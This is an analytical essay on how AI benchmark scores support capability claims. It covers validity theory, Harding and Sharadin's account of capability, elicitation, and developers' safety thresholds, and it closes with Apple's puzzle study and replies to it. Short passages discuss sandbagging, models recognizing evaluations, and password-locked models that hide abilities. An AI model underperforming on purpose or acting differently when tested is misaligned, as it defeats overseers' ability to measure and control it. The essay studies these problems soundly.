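Evidence for a benchmark always supports a particular interpretation of its scores. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick built an account of validity around inferences in 1989, and Kane (2013) refined it in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. On this account, validation means asking whether a score justifies a given conclusion or decision. A score of 82.4% might justify the conclusion that one system solves more written planning problems than another, but not a firm's decision to replace its dispatchers. For decisions, Kane also considered consequences, such as whether the decision rule is fair to different groups.

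Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's procedure to benchmarks. Researchers state the inference they want to make, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. A developer might begin with "this system can run a depot" and finish with "this system solves most written problems in which all the constraints are stated". This is good practice as long as the developer records that the evidence did not support the wider inference. Otherwise, readers may not notice that the wider claim failed.

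In their schema M ∧ A → I, a false inference I shows only that the measurement M and the assumptions A cannot both be true, as with a failed projection. For example, M could be the score of 412 out of 500, and I the claim that the system can schedule a depot's vans. A would then include at least the assumptions that the problems were not in the training data, that they represent what a depot requires, and that the scoring program accepts only workable plans. If the system cannot schedule the vans, the score is wrong or at least one assumption is. A recount can usually confirm the score, in which case at least one assumption must be false.

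Any of these assumptions could be wrong, even the one about scoring. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found faulty tasks in seven of them. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

Critics of benchmarks sometimes infer that a capability claim is false because one of the schema's assumptions is false, but this doesn't follow. Suppose someone discovers that the 500 problems leaked into the system's training data. One of the assumptions is then false, and the score no longer supports the claim that the system can schedule vans. The claim may still be true, because the system might have been able to solve the problems without having seen them. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that their conditions are sufficient for an inference but need not be necessary. To refute the claim, the critic has to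 test the system on problems that haven't leaked.

### Freiesleben's network for "reasoning"

The inferential account explains how to check a conclusion about reasoning but offers little help in deciding what reasoning is. This was Freiesleben's main objection to it in March 2026, when he argued that benchmark builders should return to Cronbach and Meehl. Kane himself acknowledged that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Borsboom's causal account gives the construct a definite status as a real cause of the scores, but Freiesleben considers that too strong a commitment for language models.

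Borsboom objected that few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology can be unambiguously identified by their place in a network. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks have been thin because it is hard to get the same people to take tests of many different constructs. A language model can be run on any number of benchmarks, which is an advantage, but more tests do not guarantee a unique place for each construct. Desai and colleagues ran dozens of benchmarks and still found reasoning and knowledge in nearly the same place.

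Freiesleben proposes a four-step design process. Researchers first write down a network that lists the tasks making up the capability and the capability's expected relations to other capabilities. Second, they build a benchmark for each task and check that its items are representative, that it agrees with independent benchmarks for the same task and, where the score stands in for a practical skill, that it predicts that skill. Third, they combine the task scores into a capability score, compute it for many models, and check whether its correlations match those in the network. Finally, they resolve any conflicts by revising the benchmarks or the network.

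For "reasoning", Freiesleben takes the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of human cognitive abilities. The theory has three levels, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence, at the top. Reasoning includes continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, as in multistep search problems. His example predicts that reasoning scores will rise with working memory scores and be independent of emotional intelligence. On this view, a benchmark of syllogisms alone would not be a reasoning benchmark, however hard the syllogisms were.

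The theory describes human minds, and the abilities of language models may be organized differently. Freiesleben concedes that applying the theory to them is a substantial assumption, but defends it as a starting point because the theory is well tested and because people who hear that a model reasons will expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons. In some studies, models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which suggests a mismatch. If that pattern held up under better tests, it would count against applying the human network to those models, and users would have good reason to drop the expectations they attach to the word "reasoning". The models might still have another useful ability that deserved a different name.

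The human theory is therefore most useful here as a source of predictions that might fail for models. Freiesleben's proposal makes such failures harder to interpret. He recommends often doubting the benchmarks first, because researchers have only begun to develop rigorous ways of validating them. That is reasonable for a first mismatch, but if researchers blamed the benchmark every time, no result could count against the nomological network. Following Cronbach and Meehl would prevent this, because they require new data after each repair and do not tolerate recurrent failures.

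His prediction that reasoning is independent of emotional intelligence has the opposite weakness, because it is likely to fail even if the network is right. When stronger models do better on most tests, reasoning scores will correlate with scores on nearly every other test, so a usable prediction has to allow for general progress.

### Three predictions for "planner"

The builders of the 500-problem benchmark could do all this on a small scale. All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose they claim that the benchmark measures a general planning ability, that this ability differs from knowing facts, and that any system above the 80% cut-off has enough of it to be useful. Before running further tests, they publish three predictions and the results that would refute them under the 5% rule.

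| Prediction | Result that would refute it | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of at least 0.6 with a second planning test | Below about 0.44 | 0.78 | Survives |
| Correlation of at most 0.3 with trivia recall, after adjusting for release date | Above about 0.48 | 0.21 | Survives |
| At least 70% success on 200 new tasks | 128 successes or fewer | 120 successes | Refuted |

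The correlations come from tests of 60 models. A different team built the second planning test, in which a system directs vans step by step in a simulated depot, so the two planning tests differ in both authors and format. If both had used written problems, a correlation of 0.78 might have come from the shared format.

The trivia result needs an adjustment because newer models tend to be better at both planning and trivia. Suppose that planning scores correlate 0.65 with trivia scores and 0.70 with release date, and that trivia scores correlate 0.80 with release date. The correlation between planning and trivia that remains after removing the effect of release date is

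(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.21.

The builders' plan has a flaw. They did not adjust the correlation between the two planning tests for release date, and a trivia quiz, with an unadjusted correlation of 0.65, would also have passed their 0.6 threshold. If the second planning test correlates 0.70 with release date too, adjusting for release date reduces its correlation with the benchmark from 0.78 to about 0.57. This is still well above the adjusted correlation of 0.21 for trivia, so the benchmark does seem to share something with the other planning test that it doesn't share with trivia. The evidence is modest, though, because with 60 models, an adjusted correlation with trivia as high as 0.45 would not have refuted the prediction. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, so these 60 provide less information than 60 independent models would.

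To test the prediction about new tasks, the builders draw 200 scheduling jobs at random from the records of depots that had no part in the benchmark. The system that scored 412 succeeds on 120 of them, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67% and excludes 70%. If the system's true success rate were 70%, it would succeed on 120 or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. The prediction covered every system above the cut-off, so this one system refutes it, provided the jobs were a fair sample and the harness worked.

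"Planner" can no longer mean a system that both scores 80% on the benchmark and will handle at least 70% of new jobs, so the category loses the prediction that a delivery firm cares about. It still has its two correlations, so the benchmark may be a fair way to rank systems by planning ability, even though reaching the cut-off doesn't guarantee that success rate. Similarly, ImageNet rankings carried over to new images, but absolute scores did not.

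The builders could now repair the category by raising the cut-off to 90%, restricting "planner" to written problems, or promising 55% success instead of 70%. The 55% figure fits the result perfectly, but only because the builders chose it after seeing the result. By Cronbach and Meehl's rule, each repair creates a new construct, and the 200 jobs that prompted it cannot also be evidence for it. The builders need another 200 jobs and must again state in advance what result would count as a failure. If the revised versions keep failing, they should give up the label.

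A skeptic who made a prediction beforehand would have taken a similar risk. Suppose the skeptic had said that the system only handles textbook puzzles and would succeed on at most half of the real jobs. A system with a true success rate of 50% would succeed on 120 or more of 200 jobs only about 0.3% of the time, so the same result also refutes the skeptic's prediction.

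## What it means to have or lack a capability

The planning system succeeded on 120 of 200 new jobs (60%), which refuted its builders' prediction of at least 70%. This result did not refute the looser statement that the system can schedule a depot's vans, because "can" concerns what the system would do under suitable conditions. The builders could reply that their prompt was clumsy or that the harness supplied no street map. Such a reply is sometimes correct, just as someone who plays badly on a broken piano may still be able to play the piano.

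### Ability and performance

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use an imaginary expert named Kevin to illustrate that someone can have an ability and still make mistakes when using it. Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, and he keeps this ability even in a dark room, where he makes mistakes. Cognitive scientists call the ability his competence and what he does on a particular occasion his performance.

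To apply this distinction to a language model, we have to decide where the model ends and its conditions begin. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the mathematical function that scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They count the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, and the harness as background conditions, and they regard this boundary as largely a convention. If we draw the boundary there, GPT-6 Astra had the same abilities with both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, although its scores differed widely.

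Reliably doing X in one set of background conditions is not enough to show that a model can do X. According to Harding and Sharadin, people in machine learning generally assume that it is. If the prompt contains the answers to a hundred sums, a model can copy them out reliably without being able to add. Likewise, someone who remembers the labels on a hundred vases could sort them perfectly without being able to sort unfamiliar ones.

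### "If it tried"

Harding and Sharadin repair the account with an idea that philosophers have applied to human abilities since G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, namely that people can do something if they would do it if they tried. In their version, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across many tasks:

If the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the output succeeds at X.

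"Trying" is their shorthand for the first half of this conditional, and it doesn't imply that the model has a will. To check whether a model is trying to add when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", testers change the prompt in two ways. The answer should change when they replace 23 with 24, but stay the same when they reword the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", since the sum is still 57. A model that answers 57 because it was instructed to always output 57 fails the first check, and one that picks random numbers between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second.

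BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether premises entail a conclusion. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, could largely explain its scores. BERT did much worse on examples they wrote to make the shortcuts give the wrong answer. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, something other than inference better explained its correct answers.

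The conditional also helps explain what prompting and training do. Worked examples in a prompt make a model more likely to attempt the intended task, while asking it to write out its steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Developers use human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly reduces how often a model attempts such tasks, since hostile prompts or a little further training can undo the effect. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

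They acknowledge a difficult case. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to try to produce hate speech. We would probably say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest also requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model, which they measure by how likely the model is to take that action.

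### Which failures count

The claim that a model would succeed at a task if it tried is unfalsifiable when success is the only evidence of trying. A parent may insist that a child would get top marks if he applied himself, and take every low mark as proof that he hadn't. A developer could excuse a model's failures in the same way.

Harding and Sharadin avoid this because their check for trying doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives 56 for 23 + 34, 57 for 24 + 34, and 56 again when someone rewords the original question. The model has tried to add and failed. They also want testers to register the check in advance, discard outputs that don't pass it, and calculate the success rate from the rest.

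The discarding can still hide incompetence, since some systems are bad at a task precisely because their answers change with irrelevant wording. Suppose a system attempts 200 scheduling jobs. On 40 of them its plan stays the same when the job is reworded, and 38 of those plans work. On the other 160 its plan changes with the wording and usually fails. The protocol would discard those 160 and credit the system with a 95% success rate, while a delivery firm would see it fail on most jobs. Harding and Sharadin advise more caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks, but they set no limit. Testers could set one, for instance by stating beforehand that a system fails if it tries on fewer than 90% of the jobs.

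The check can also count a failure that it shouldn't. A model whose sums are always one too low may be bad at adding, or it may be adding correctly and then subtracting one, which researchers call sandbagging if the model is deliberately underperforming on the test. The outputs are identical in both cases, so no change to the prompt within that test will distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior alone can't always settle what explains an output and that testers may have to look inside the model. Developers face this problem in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its own case for safety the possibility that models recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

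### Stating a theory of capability first

Whereas Harding and Sharadin offer one definition of capability, Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should choose among several and announce their choice before interpreting any score. Most evaluators report average accuracy. They thereby assume what psychologists call classical test theory, on which a score is a true score plus random error and every item is equally informative. Item response theory instead gives the probability of a correct answer to item i as

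Pr(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ),

where θ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. On this theory, two models with equal accuracy can have different abilities if their mistakes fall on items with different values of a.

Another theory treats a capability as a set of skills that a model either has or lacks. A model with the skills an item requires may still slip, and one without them may guess correctly. This lets us calculate how strong the evidence from a failure is. If the chance of a slip is 10% and that of a lucky guess is 20%, a model without the skills is eight times as likely to fail as a model with them (0.8 / 0.1). Five independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks the skills by 8⁵, or about 33,000.

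Several failures are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent, and Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems' errors seldom are. The errors depend systematically on phrasing, sampling settings and context. If the same bad prompt caused five failures, together they are little more evidence than one. A long list of failures in a single harness can therefore look far more conclusive than it is.

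The two papers' standards can also lead to different conclusions from the same results. Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions in which a model does best, whereas Jo and Wilson, in their worked example, average over the natural ways of phrasing a question. Suppose a model gets 90% of problems right with one phrasing and 50% with each of four others, all equally common, and that "can" requires 80%. By Harding and Sharadin's standard it can solve the problems, provided it is really trying when it gets 90%. By the averaging standard it can't, because its average is 58%. A customer who has no control over phrasing should care about the average, while someone worried about misuse should care about the best phrasing, because an attacker will look for it. Jo and Wilson don't think any theory is best for every purpose, but naming one in advance prevents anyone from choosing between the two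 scores after seeing both.

### One success and many failures

"The model cannot do X" means that the model would not reliably do X under any conditions. Reliable success under one set of conditions refutes this claim, but failure under ten sets doesn't prove it, because the model might succeed under an eleventh. Harding and Sharadin's protocol doesn't account for this. Testers conclude that the model lacks the ability if it succeeds under none of the several sets of conditions they try, although the definition covers every possible set.

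Claims about what a model can do in a particular deployment avoid this problem. Harding and Sharadin distinguish this kind of ability, where the developer has fixed everything except what users type, from a general ability. For example, a perfect content filter would remove a chatbot's ability to give out dangerous instructions but leave the underlying model's ability intact. It is therefore easier to show that a chatbot lacks an ability than that its underlying model does, but showing this gives no assurance about what someone who stole the model could do with it.

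The word "reliably" makes a claim of inability harder to refute, because one correct answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random, which could produce any correct answer by chance but has almost no capabilities. Suppose again that "can" requires 80% success, and that a model succeeds on 47 of 50 tasks in some harness. If its true success rate there were 80%, it would do this well only about 0.6% of the time, so the result is good evidence against "cannot".

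The evidence is much weaker if the testers tried 100 harnesses and reported only the best. Even if the true rate were 80% with every harness, the chance of at least one score of 47 or more would be about 43%, assuming independent results. The testers should rerun the winning harness on fresh tasks.

Failures can refute statistical claims too. If a model fails 300 times in a row in one harness, we can reject the claim that it succeeds there at least 1% of the time, since a model that did would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. Claims of ability and inability are about equally testable under fixed conditions, and the asymmetry between them comes from conditions that nobody has tried.

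An 80% success rate is also too high a standard for dangerous tasks. An attacker who can make 300 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

### Elicitation

Anyone who wants evidence that a model lacks a capability has to try hard to bring that capability out, for example with better prompts, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation. A failure after serious elicitation is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

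It is hard to know whether an attempt to elicit a capability was good enough. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied this problem by training models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so they knew which abilities were hidden. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover those abilities without the password. The researchers warned that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply such demonstrations, as could happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people testing it.

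Strictly speaking, further training creates a new model on Harding and Sharadin's view. But they argue that if a little training is enough to produce an ability, the original model probably had it already, and they suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computing required. This could make claims of inability more testable. "Nobody can get this model to do X with less than 1% of the computing used to train it" is still a universal claim, but it specifies how much computing a critic may use to refute it.

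Developers have sometimes failed to meet much simpler standards. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. The company thought it had probably not underestimated its models substantially. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

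### Safety thresholds

Those evaluations were part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to what it can do. Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company with such a framework needs grounds for saying that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but testing supports that kind of claim least well.

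In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary protections, ASL-2, only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. The next level, ASL-3, added stronger defenses against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it. The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that in internal tests the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had.

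Calling Claude Opus 4 an ASL-3 model means that Anthropic had not ruled out the relevant capability, not that the model has it. The same could be true of a harmless model that nobody had tested properly. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the capability threshold. Because that would mean claiming that the model lacks the capability, taking a model out of ASL-3 requires strong evidence, while doubt is enough to put it there. This rule is reasonable if a dangerous model with weak safeguards would do more harm than a harmless one with strong safeguards.

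Anthropic had taken a greater risk of being refuted with its previous model. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require ASL-3. One convincing demonstration that the model could give novices substantial help with such weapons would have overturned that decision.

OpenAI has applied its Preparedness Framework similarly. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 it likewise said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The version of the framework adopted in April 2025 also sets a standard for elicitation, under which testers should use a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a capable attacker could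 achieve. A poor result in such a test is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the capability, but an outsider who got the dangerous result from the same model would overturn that conclusion.

### A threshold met by expectation

Claims of inability become harder to defend as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided to supplement those judgments with a published report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

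Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a different threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

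In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed research progress accelerating by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined an unredacted version of the evidence. It calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, Zinner reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. A measured doubling would refute the claim that the models had not crossed the threshold, provided automation caused enough of it. But hardly anyone could measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added that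 much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations.

On November 10, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. It makes sense to act on expectations because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it has already happened. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so if progress failed to double next year, it could say that the doubling was still to come.

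### A measure that needs no elicitation

A developer could avoid elicitation by measuring something that doesn't depend on prompts. The leading candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

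Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o, which had an overall capability score of 127, and o3, which scored 149. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's article also compares o3 with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

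Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training methods in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a finished model lacks a dangerous capability. He proposes that companies also track finished models' overall capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two measures also depend on elicitation, since a low score could mean that the testers had not found the right conditions.

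## Deciding what a failed prediction refutes

When a system fails a test that its developers expected it to pass, they can conclude either that it lacks the capability or that the test is flawed. Skeptics face a similar choice when a system passes a test they expected it to fail. Logic alone doesn't settle which conclusion to draw, and philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to decide.

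### The Duhem–Quine problem

A failed prediction refutes only the combination of a hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions used to derive the prediction. At least one of them is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone.

Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. Newton had treated light as a stream of particles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and many physicists concluded that it could not consist of particles. Duhem objected that the prediction also depended on Newton's assumptions about how water acts on the particles. A physicist could have kept the particle hypothesis and changed those assumptions. Duhem thought no rule could determine when a physicist should stop defending a hypothesis, and that the decision required "good sense".

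Duhem said that an experiment in physics cannot refute an isolated hypothesis. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He added that we can keep any statement if we make drastic enough changes to our other beliefs. In an extreme case, we can say that we hallucinated the observation that contradicted it.

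Duhem's claim is easier to defend than the stronger one, and it is enough to cause trouble for benchmarks. In 1960 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected to the stronger claim, arguing that nothing guarantees a suitable replacement assumption in every case. If a system misses deliveries for a year, its developer can't save the claim that it schedules vans reliably by saying that some assumption must be false. The developer has to name the assumption, and it may turn out to be true. Even when the developer can save the claim by replacing an assumption, doing so may not be reasonable.

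### Checking the assumptions separately

The assumptions behind a benchmark result are fairly predictable, and testers can check most of them without first deciding whether the model can reason.

| Assumption | How it can fail | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean items | A puzzle has no solution, or its wording is ambiguous | Solve each item with a search program, or have experts try it |
| Correct answer key | The key contains errors, or the scoring program accepts bad answers | Submit some answers that experts have confirmed and some that they have rejected |
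| Suitable metric | All-or-nothing scoring hides partial success | Score the same outputs by another rule |
| Adequate harness | The software drops earlier messages or cuts answers short | Read the logs, then rerun the test with more memory or shorter answers |
| Unseen data | The model met the items in training | Write new items of the same kind and difficulty |

Saxon and colleagues point out that a model's score on one test set often predicts its score on similar sets for the same task. A clear break in that pattern can therefore be evidence of a leak.

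When these assumptions fail, they also shift scores in different directions. A leak normally raises a score, so it can explain a success but not a failure. The reverse is true of a harness that forgets earlier messages, which normally lowers a score. This is why optimists tend to complain about harnesses and skeptics about training data. Both suspicions are reasonable, and both can be tested with the checks above.

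A failed trial is stronger evidence against a capability if testers have already checked the test's assumptions. Suppose we are 80% sure that a system can schedule vans. It fails 5% of trials if it can schedule vans and the test harness works, and 90% otherwise. If the harness has a 50% chance of working, a failed trial lowers our confidence in the system from 80% to about 68%. If earlier checks have made us 98% sure that the harness works, the same failure lowers it to about 23%.

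### Popper's rule and Lakatos's

Popper accepted that a theory's defender can always blame a failed prediction on something else. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he listed the usual ways of doing so: introducing an ad hoc hypothesis, changing a definition, or doubting the experimenter's reliability or the theorist's acumen. All of them are common in arguments about AI. After a model fails, someone will suggest, perhaps correctly, that the servers were overloaded, that the task was never part of "reasoning", that the testers can't write prompts, or that the critic doesn't understand language models.

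Popper's rule was to accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole set of claims easier to refute. An ad hoc rescue saves a claim from a failed prediction without adding any new testable consequence. "The servers must have been overloaded" is an ad hoc rescue unless the developer also predicts that the model will score at least 70% when server load is low and invites the critic to rerun the test. Popper also allowed changes of definition, but he required scientists to treat the result as a new system and test it afresh.

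A revision can follow this rule and still be wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so he proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the sun. Nobody could confirm that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals followed the rule, because astronomers could look for the planets.

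It can be hard to tell whether a revision is ad hoc. Popper's example of an ad hoc revision was the hypothesis that objects contract in the direction of their motion, which physicists had introduced to explain why they could not detect the earth's motion through the ether. Grünbaum pointed out that this hypothesis had testable consequences, and Popper conceded that it was less ad hoc than he had thought.

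In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos, a former colleague of Popper's, proposed assessing a whole series of theories, which he called a research program, rather than judging each theory alone as Popper had. A program's defenders protect a "hard core" of claims by revising the auxiliary assumptions around it, which Lakatos considered acceptable. A program is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating if the revisions only account for past failures. On this view, someone may treat "language models can reason" as a hard core and blame the harness for every failed prediction, as long as doing so keeps leading to new predictions that turn out to be correct.

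The main objection to Lakatos is that we may be able to judge a research program only in hindsight. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him, and for decades his defenders blamed impure samples, without success. About a century later, physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's program had looked hopeless but turned out to contain a good idea. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend asked why defenders who may wait should not wait a little longer. Lakatos replied that people may stick with a degenerating program as long as they admit its poor record.

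That is a fair answer for chemists, but it is not much help to a firm that has to decide this month whether to buy a system. The firm can use a cruder rule. When someone blames a failed prediction on an assumption, the firm can ask them for a test of that assumption and a date, and treat the original prediction as refuted until the results arrive.

### Apple's puzzles

These standards are harder to apply while an argument is still going on. In June 2025 Apple researchers released a paper that some readers took as proof that language models can't reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and used four puzzles whose size they could vary while the rules stayed the same:

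- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
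- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked each move, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. The models had up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt, and the researchers analyzed 25 attempts at each size.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, around eight or nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

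The researchers hypothesized, roughly, that a model with a general ability to reason from rules should keep solving a puzzle as the puzzle gets larger. The prediction failed, and they attributed the failure to the models' reasoning.

### The reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test instead. One complaint was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had received zeros on unsolvable puzzles. This was correct, and anyone could confirm it without taking a view on whether models reason. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those puzzles but maintained that their finding stood, since most models had already failed with three pairs.

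The other complaint was about the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 or 13 disks, but the models failed at eight or nine, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier draft of the comment assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. After readers objected that models don't do this, Lawsen argued instead that they stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. One model did stop "to avoid making this too long".

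The new explanation is testable, although it looks like an attempt to save the conclusion after an earlier explanation failed. If models stop early to save space, they should do better when asked for only a few moves at a time.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, though in too few trials for firm statistics. This is good evidence that the models can state the method. But Apple's researchers were asking whether models can carry out the steps, and the result is weak evidence about that because such a program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorized.

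In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered the complaint about length with data. In the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, the first illegal move usually came around move 100, long before a model could reach its output limit. They also tested whether random token choices caused the failures by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick the likeliest token. It then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

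In another experiment, they put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, found that the models did no better, and inferred that models have trouble even executing given steps. This is less convincing than it sounds. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi was the standard recursive one, but the one for Checker Jumping was a backtracking search that tries every legal move and returns when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it would still have had to do the searching.

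### The replications

Other researchers soon tested the assumption about length. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models write out Tower of Hanoi solutions in a single pass, and never saw an answer cut off.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and giving it the resulting position before each new request. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. A limit on answer length, real or imagined, therefore can't fully explain the failures.

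River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple's researchers had used for their three-pair puzzle. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which have few solutions. A boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, which makes the 100-pair result less impressive. But the model still had to repeat that routine for nearly 200 crossings without an error, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't sustain long sequences of steps.

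### Small errors that add up

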